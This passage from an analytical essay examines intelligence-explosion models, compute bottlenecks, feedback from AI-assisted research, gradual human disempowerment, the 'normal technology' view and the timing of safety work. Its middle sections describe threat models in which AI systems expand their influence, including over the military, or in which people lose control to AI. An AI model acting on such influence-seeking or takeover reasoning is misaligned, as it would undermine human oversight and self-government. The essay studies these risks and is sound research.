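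They explain the answer with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. The number of researchers doubles each time but the work triples, so progress "fizzles". If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and efficiency approaches infinity at eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

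Eth and Davidson summarize this in one quantity, *r*, the number of times software doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before and growth is hyperbolic. The table assumes, as their examples do, that the first doubling takes a month.

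| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 31 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | equally long | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 37 percent shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out some improvements made after training and most gains in what AI can do, as opposed to how efficiently it does it. Eth and Davidson think each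 omission could double the estimate, which brings them to a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments and the imagined AI researchers would not.

Their final range runs from a thousandfold improvement in under four months to the same improvement in 85 years. The corrections are based on judgement rather than data, and are about as large as the measurement they correct. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a loop would make progress accelerate.

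In the row for *r* = 0.7, the loop fizzles but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which supports the view that a short burst would be enough. Eth and Davidson compare this to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including the gains from new chips and higher spending. A fizzle with fixed hardware would therefore roughly match today's pace for a year, at a time when AI could already replace AI researchers. For AI as a whole to improve faster than it does now, *r* would have to be higher or the supply of chips would have to keep growing.

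The table also assumes that progress is already fast in the first month. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and they expect the doubling time to fall to a month or two because the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. This jump in the rate of progress comes before *r* has any effect. They admit that the jump could be smaller at first. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

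If *r* starts above 1, the size of the burst depends on how far software can improve before it nears a limit and *r* falls. Nobody has measured this limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human does by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one author said the study's estimates came partly from asking people how far efficiency could rise beyond the level of the brain. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the study assumed, and that the study should have given more probability to very dramatic explosions. The limit has the least evidence behind it of any of these numbers, but it determines whether a loop with *r* above 1 is a bounded acceleration or the beginning of a singularity.

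### Computing power and training time

AI researchers learn a lot from experiments that run on chips. If chips are scarce, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that researchers and computing power start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a millionfold while computing power stays the same. Research output then rises about 250,000-fold if σ = 2, not quite twofold if σ = 0.5, and not at all if σ = 0.

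Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI developers. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, and an explosion could happen on fixed hardware. In a second model, which accounts for the growing computation needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ is close to zero. They warn that their data on wages and research computing are limited. The same evidence therefore supports opposite answers, depending on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

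Eth and Davidson expect that AI researchers can often work around a fixed supply of chips. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also catch faulty experiments before running them, stop others early, and concentrate on methods that need little computation, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. These replies work if small models reliably predict how large ones behave. They don't help where an idea works only at the largest scale, because fixed hardware also fixes the number of full-scale experiments, however little computation the small ones need. Eth and Davidson acknowledge a related problem. Past researchers could make the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and these would run out if the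 hardware stopped growing.

Training takes time as well, often months for a leading model. A developer who makes training 30 times more efficient could train a system that is effectively ten times larger in a third of the time. If each training run is shorter than the last, the total wait stays finite, so Eth and Davidson expect training time only to delay an explosion. This argument defends an eventual singularity better than it defends a short burst, because a year's delay is a serious problem for a prediction that several years of progress will happen in one, while it hardly affects a prediction about the final level of intelligence.

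A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examines whether AI can take over the work that still requires human researchers. It treats the tasks in AI research as complements, which means that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Progress makes AI more efficient at the tasks it already does and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The efficiency gains soon stop speeding up research, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm in which one tenth can't be sped up. But if AI learned to do all but a hundredth of the work, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. This kind of bottleneck can therefore shrink as AI improves, and what matters is how quickly. The model doesn't cover the shortage of computing power for experiments, so it can't settle the disagreement over σ.

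### Which objections still apply to a burst

Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is much weaker against the claim of a short burst, because a burst needs only a handful of doublings and AI has already gone through more than that. But three centuries of technological progress in ten years would still be extraordinary, and the main support for it so far is a formula fitted to much slower growth.

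Diminishing returns also matter less for a short burst, as Thorstad concedes for research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. At *r* = 0.7, the first five doublings of software take ten months and the next five take more than three and a half years, so this objection has little force against an argument that needs only the first five.

Diminishing returns build up over many rounds of improvement, but a bottleneck holds up the first round as much as the hundredth. If σ is near zero, there may be no burst at all until somebody builds more chips. The physical limit that matters then is how quickly people can build power stations and chip factories, rather than how small transistors can get, and a burst of a year or two would be over before many of those facilities were ready.

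Thorstad's last objection, that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance, is relevant to what a burst would achieve. In the Forethought models, doubling software means doubling AI's total cognitive output, which could come from twice as many equally able researchers. Thirty-two times as many researchers might discover things much faster without any of them being cleverer than a good human scientist. That could be enough to leave governments struggling to keep up, but it doesn't provide the extreme abilities by which the classic argument explained how AI could defeat all human opposition.

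### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) gives a rough test of whether AI is already driving its own acceleration. The paper defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1.

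1. The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It plays the same role as *r*, but research effort here includes computing power as well as people. Both have been roughly tripling every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.
2. The response of research to capability is the percentage by which research becomes more productive when AI gains one point on Epoch's index.
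3. The response of capability to software efficiency is about 6.5, on a scale based on the same index.

The acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents became available, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report. Multiplying 6.5 by 0.09 gives about 0.6, which is below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

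A loop of that strength can still speed up software progress while the number of researchers and chips keeps growing. In this kind of model, each improvement leads to another that is 60 percent as large. The series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … adds up to 2.5. If the feedback stayed at this level and had time to work through fully, software would improve at a steady rate, about two and a half times as fast as without the loop. This is the best quantitative support so far for the idea of a burst without a singularity.

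The estimate could easily shift in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough to pass it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

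The 9 percent is uncertain too. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about 4 times in its documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Self-reports can be wrong, and lines of code don't measure discoveries. AI companies have published almost nothing on what they spend on running AI as a researcher, one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues most want. They do think the feedback has been getting stronger, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

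Even if the product passes 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

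A burst of fast progress might also stay mostly within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI companies can quickly check whether a change makes a program run faster, so AI may improve rapidly at such work, and at mathematics and coding, but slowly at tasks whose results are hard to judge. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, so it could accelerate for some time before AI became much better at running a company, winning an argument or planning a military campaign.

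## The views on which AI changes the world slowly

AI could become very good at improving software long before it changes how companies, governments and families work. Some writers who accept that this wider change may come gradually think people could still lose control of their future little by little, without any AI system seizing it. Others think people will have time to adapt and stay in charge, as they did with electricity and the internet.

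### Failures that build up

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential early account of slow failure. In the first of its two parts, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which isn't always what they want. For example, a police force that uses AI to bring down reported crime might discourage reports instead of preventing crimes. If most institutions did something similar, society could gradually go badly wrong while its statistics looked excellent. In the second part, training produces some AI systems that tend to expand their own influence, and these eventually dominate and cause a sudden breakdown.

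Only the first part involves no takeover. In the comments under his post, Christiano confirmed that "influence" includes control of the military. He also expected the first part to be brief. He had tried to describe it in a way that didn't depend on his views about a singularity, but he did expect one, and with it a takeover by force perhaps a year after things went wrong.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the slow stage could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had already lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. Without a singularity, people would have longer to undo the damage, and nothing would quickly make the failure final. Anyone who accepts the first part of Christiano's account but rejects the singularity therefore has to explain why people wouldn't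 undo the damage over the following decades.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, which are abrupt, from "accumulative" ones, in which lesser harms wear down society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario as manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

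Harms that are survivable individually could add up to a collapse. Suppose a severe global shock happens in 5 percent of years, and a healthy society has a 1 percent chance of never recovering from it. The chance of collapse over fifty years is then about 2.5 percent. If accumulated damage raises the chance of never recovering to 20 percent, the fifty-year risk rises to almost 40 percent, even though shocks are no more frequent. The risk could rise this way without a singularity, but the size of the increase depends on how much AI weakens society's ability to recover. AI could also strengthen that ability, for example by helping people develop vaccines or repair software.

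### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without a final shock or an AI system that seeks power. Institutions serve people partly because people influence them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But they think a more important reason is that institutions depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so companies need people as both workers and customers. For example, a person can reliably buy coffee because many others earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the buyer has earned money too.

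Governments need people to pay taxes, work as officials and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Harmful ideologies have also had limits, because a movement that destroys its followers runs out of people to spread it. AI could remove both governments' dependence on citizens and movements' dependence on human followers.

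| Institution | What it needs from people now | What could replace them | Why the replacement is attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | AI workers, and AI systems that invest and buy | Companies that keep close human oversight lose to faster rivals |
| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers, consent | Taxes on AI profits, automated offices, police and armies | AI is cheaper and more obedient, and rival states use it |
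| Culture | People who create ideas and pass them on | AI-generated content and AI companions | AI is cheap, personal and endlessly patient |

Each decision to replace people with AI makes sense to whoever makes it. People who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which leaves fewer skilled humans and makes automation more necessary. A country that keeps humans in every post may fall behind one that doesn't. Humanity can therefore lose influence even if nobody wants that and every AI system does what its owner asked.

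Repairing one institution can also put more strain on another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could support everyone by taxing AI companies. People would have an income, but they would depend on a government that no longer relied on taxing their earnings. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation could spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over the economy and the state. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. If absolute disempowerment were global and permanent, it would clearly be an existential catastrophe.

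Whether relative disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends on how much it matters that people direct their own future, and not only that they live well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes work by Adam Bales that distinguishes domination (AI systems exercise power over people), incapacitation (they undermine people's ability to get desirable things), and disenfranchisement (they play the key role in determining humanity's future). A comfortable world that people no longer direct would involve disenfranchisement, but not necessarily domination or incapacitation.

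Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can do almost every job at least as well as people and more cheaply, which is a strong assumption even though it doesn't require AI a thousand times more intelligent than people. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages today are therefore no evidence that people's economic influence is safe.

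### Ownership, votes, warnings and resistance

People could lose their jobs and still own the companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes rapidly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But how strong this reply is depends on the pace of growth. If an owner's wealth grows 5 percent a year while the economy grows 20 percent, the owner's share of the economy halves in just over five years. If wealth grows 3 percent a year and the economy 4 percent, halving takes more than seventy years. Doubts about explosive growth therefore make ownership look like better protection for people who own something.

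*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, and automated police would stop protests before they grew.

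The comparison with oil states shows that governments can neglect citizens they don't need, but not that an established democracy would decay. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. But Norway still taxes and employs its citizens, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that had stopped needing them.

Honest AI advisers might warn people in time, but a warning wouldn't change incentives. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Yet even if a company's adviser explains that delegating decisions to AI will eventually disempower everyone, the company will still lose customers if it alone stops delegating. Advisers would be more useful if they helped rivals reach and enforce agreements. AI capable of running an economy might be good at this, but it might also make cooperation harder by giving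 governments more influence over what people believe. There is little evidence about which effect would be larger.

Jedlička objects that in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment*, every feedback loop makes things worse and hardly anyone fights back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, rural rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters have demanded rules on AI through strikes and collective bargaining. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

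These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline. Jedlička concedes, though, that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects, and he expects serious social conflict over AI. Resistance in only some countries might not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies may then be the ones whose people have lost the most influence.

Permanence is the hardest part of disempowerment to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible". They point out that past oppressive systems relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs, a weakness an automated state might not have.

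That removes one route to recovery, but others might remain, such as conflict between AI-run states. If people had a constant 5 percent chance of regaining influence each decade, they would have a 99 percent chance of regaining it within a thousand years. For the loss to be permanent, the chance would have to fall almost to zero and stay there, or people would have to die out first.

### AI as normal technology

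In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal".

People who expect AI to change the world slowly divide the process into three stages: inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use the products well. Faster invention doesn't do much to speed up the other two stages. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

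Serious mistakes slow adoption further. A sepsis detector from the medical-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point someone had often spotted the problem. The risk of serious mistakes can also slow learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of practice against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand road tests only as fast as safety allowed.

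Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for human control on the difference between capability and power. An AI system can be very good at a task without having the money, access or authority to do great harm. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will gain power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep the systems from gaining power, using audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and permissions limited to what each task requires.

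They expect this to work because they think AI on its own will rarely do much better than people using AI tools. That would be doubtful if AI became much better than trained people at, for example, persuading others to act against their own interests, but they predict it won't. They don't accept tests in which people are persuaded to give a small bonus to charity as evidence of such an ability, because people often donate voluntarily.

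Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than Kulveit and colleagues about competition between companies. Mining, meatpacking and aviation all went through periods when companies neglected safety to get ahead, and regulation ended those periods by making companies bear the costs of that neglect. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if a human has to approve every AI decision, the human usually becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less careful rival. They think errors will limit how much control companies hand over, since poorly controlled AI is bad for business. This limit works while AI is unreliable, but gradual disempowerment would happen once AI was reliable enough for companies to profit from handing over control. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, discusses an interview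 in which Narayanan seemed to describe a future where chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. Those executives would still formally be in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues would say they had lost influence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where the pressure to hand control to AI may be especially strong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders may come to think it irresponsible to keep slower human operators, although human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past.

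### Resilience and the dispute with AI 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favour resilience, the ability to withstand and adapt to harm, over drastic attempts to keep dangerous AI out of circulation. They defend this policy in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's effects on jobs but is much more worried about safety.

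Governments could partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor say models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They conclude that restrictions gain little time unless governments also control what people can publish. Resilience helps wherever an attack comes from. For example, hospitals and power companies can use AI to find flaws in their own software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

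They also reply that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganizing a company. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well defenders prepare. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan had described the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 essay is more pessimistic, calling the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and partly blaming decades of procedural obstacles. Those obstacles could cause resilience to fail even if it is the right policy.

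*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the most direct criticism of these views. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. The paper says that within two to ten years, AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become capable enough to make the supposed limits on how fast it can change the world irrelevant. Anyone who doubts a singularity will find this less persuasive, but a weaker form of the criticism still applies, because human-level AI might be enough to overcome many of the limits.

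Narayanan and Kapoor came close to granting this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI 2027 team that Asterisk published in November 2025. The statement defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Both sides agree that if developers built and deployed it within ten years, it would not be a normal technology. Workers who lost one task to AI couldn't rely on moving to another, because AI would also be better at switching tasks.

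The three AI 2027 authors who signed gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would require a long process of learning from the real world, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The normal-technology view therefore involves rejecting much more than a singularity, so a reader who agrees with Thorstad needs separate reasons to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor.

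High test scores would not refute the normal-technology view, because both sides think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Evidence of self-improvement would matter more. A footnote to the joint statement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier admission that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The two sides also agree that alignment is unsolved, that today's AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

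### How slow change affects the four conclusions

Gradual disempowerment is a reason to act soon even without an intelligence explosion. People can limit AI more easily while companies and governments still need them, so waiting makes limits harder to impose, even if the worst harm is far off. But how long people have is uncertain. Andrew Critch, a researcher who expects a gradual automation of industry to put humanity at risk, put a 40 percent chance on people ceding control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. Those dates depend on when he expects general AI to arrive. On the normal-technology view, most change takes decades and policy can adapt along the way, although defences against misuse can't wait for companies to adopt AI.

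The two views differ most over correcting mistakes. Gradual disempowerment could leave people decades to change course through elections and new laws. But whoever makes each correction first loses money or power, and people may not recognize the harm while they are getting richer. Slower growth gives them more time but doesn't remove these incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to be small enough for companies and regulators to learn from, as they did with aircraft and factories. Their optimism is justified only if society can recover from the worst failures.

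Neither view supports the idea that a single AI system will take over. In gradual disempowerment, influence passes to many systems and institutions, and none has to defeat the others. A small group of people might still use automated police and armies to rule, but that is a separate danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent even very capable systems from gaining enough power to take over.

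Gradual disempowerment keeps the stakes high, because a permanent loss of human influence would shape the far future. But it gives no reason to expect that the dangerous period will be short, or that risk will stay low afterward. Institutions could face the same pressure to replace people for as long as AI remained cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what will follow the world of advanced AI they describe. In their 2026 essay, they say AI won't be the last powerful digital technology with both helpful and harmful uses, so they expect governments to face similar questions again.

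## Whether action is urgent

If AI will take decades to become dangerous, governments and donors might do better to leave most of the work for later. Thorstad argued for waiting because today's safety methods may not suit later AI and because later generations will be richer and better informed. These reasons depend on the threat being distant. Doubts about a singularity don't establish that, since a threat can be close even if no singularity is coming.

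### What doubts about growth can delay

Thorstad questions how AI would grow after reaching human level, not when it would get there. His argument is therefore a reason to expect the danger later only if AI must be far beyond human level to be dangerous, or if the obstacles he describes also slow progress toward human level.

In the first case, the length of the delay depends on how far away dangerous AI is. One way to measure that distance is in years of progress at today's pace. The table compares a constant pace with a hypothetical one that doubles every year.

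| Progress still needed, at today's pace | Wait if the pace stays the same | Wait if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years' worth | 2 years | 15 months |
| 5 years' worth | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 20 years' worth | 20 years | 3.9 years |
| 50 years' worth | 50 years | 5.2 years |

Rejecting the acceleration lengthens the shortest wait by nine months and the longest by almost 45 years. People who think AI becomes dangerous only when it is vastly more intelligent than humans would then lose most of their reason to hurry. People who fear systems somewhat better than the best humans at hacking, strategy and persuasion would lose much less of theirs, provided those abilities would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

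The second case needs evidence about the years before human-level AI. Toby Ord, who thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, gave some in a conversation with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Companies increased their computing power partly by spending more money and moving existing chips to AI, neither of which can continue indefinitely. Recent leaps have also come mostly in mathematics and coding, where a system can attempt a problem repeatedly and check the answer. To learn to run a profitable café that way, an AI system would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. These constraints are much like Thorstad's resource limits and bottlenecks, and they could slow progress while AI is still well below human level.

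It is unclear whether they are already doing so. In a report released on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities at the company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the findings that bear most directly on Thorstad's objections. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, and an Anthropic co-founder said the redacted evidence could have helped competitors.

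In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to reach a very different view. He looked at the length of real research tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Inside OpenAI, this length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario or in extrapolations from METR's earlier measurements. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, and METR relied mostly on well-specified tests, so they could both be right about what they measured. Together, their findings leave room for delays before human-level AI but do not come close to showing that it is decades away.

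### Starting now or waiting

Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares the reasons for working on such risks early and late. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness". Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Had they waited, they could have put the same effort into a better target.

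Other kinds of work are more valuable early on. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more wasted effort. Training and better organization bring benefits for longer if they happen sooner. Recruitment compounds, so one extra hour at the beginning might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, with each finished before the next begins, though Ord was least sure of this reason.

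Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. At the time, the experts in a survey he cited put a 50 percent chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent of them gave the same odds for 2050. Even with a threat 25 to 35 years away, he still advised people to act, first by building up people, money and influence, and later by doing most of the specialist work.

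The economist Philip Trammell makes a related argument about money in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018). He says that if a donor doesn't expect to learn anything, whether to give now or later depends roughly on whether investments grow faster than the cost of doing good. The difference can be enormous over long periods. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do more good*, $1,000 growing at 5 percent a year becomes $17 million after two centuries.

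AI risk involves shorter periods. At a real return of 5 percent, a fund grows 1.28 times in five years and 4.3 times in thirty. If a threat is thirty years away, a donor should invest a dollar unless spending it today would do over four times as much good as spending a dollar at the end. If the threat is five years away, today's dollar has to do only 28 percent more good. Ord's guesses were about hours of work rather than dollars, but they suggest that specific research worth a tenth as much as later research would fall far short of the thirty-year threshold, while recruitment worth ten times as much would easily exceed it.

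The threshold is lower if doing good becomes more expensive over time. If the cost rises 3 percent a year, perhaps because researchers' wages rise, investing for thirty years multiplies what the fund can achieve by only 1.8. If it rises 5 percent a year, waiting gains nothing.

A donor who waits also risks being too late. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Ord considers writing another book, which would take about five years to have much effect. He gives a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, which cuts the book's expected value by 20 percent. The same applies to the fund if money is useless once such AI arrives. Five years of investment returns would multiply the fund's value by 1.28, but the risk of being late reduces the expected gain to a factor of about 1.02 (1.28 × 0.8), so waiting gains almost nothing. Anyone who thinks the yearly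 chance of arrival is above about 4.8 percent should expect to lose by waiting, unless they learn something valuable in the meantime.

Trammell thought in 2018 that learning should outweigh everything else, since nobody had a good way to forecast the long-run effects of giving. But some learning requires people to do the work now. Ord made the same exception in 2014, saying that early specialist research could show whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. In 2026 he added that safety and governance work is more neglected now than it is likely to be later, so direct work is more valuable today. He thinks this matters more for some projects than the chance of finishing too late.

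Chances to act can also disappear. In *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, Trammell (2020) writes that donors have to weigh, among other questions, whether high-impact opportunities will soon vanish. Gradual disempowerment would close off chances to limit AI.

Not everyone has to make the same choice. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models donors who differ in patience and finds that the patient ones often invest everything for long periods. Ord similarly wants people working on AI to divide the possible arrival dates among themselves. Someone who can get a safety rule adopted next year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to reach high office over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

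Thorstad's point about later kinds of AI is strong for distant threats. Ord observes that large language models did not exist nine years before his 2026 essay, so research aimed at AI thirty years away may well concern the wrong kind of system. The point is much weaker if dangerous AI is only a few years away. In that case, doubting a singularity makes today's safety research look more useful. An intelligence explosion could produce several new kinds of AI in a few months, while under gradual progress the first dangerous systems are more likely to resemble the ones researchers can already study.

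The argument that later generations will be richer and better informed has a similar limit. It doesn't apply over five years, because the same people would still have to solve the problem, with slightly more money but less time.

### When forecasters expect powerful AI

How much weight these arguments deserve depends on when powerful AI arrives, and forecasters disagree by more than twenty years. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which revised its forecast five days after METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from the public, has two widely followed questions about general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts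 and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, on the same condition |
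| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", which must also manage physical tasks such as assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
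| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, on the same condition |

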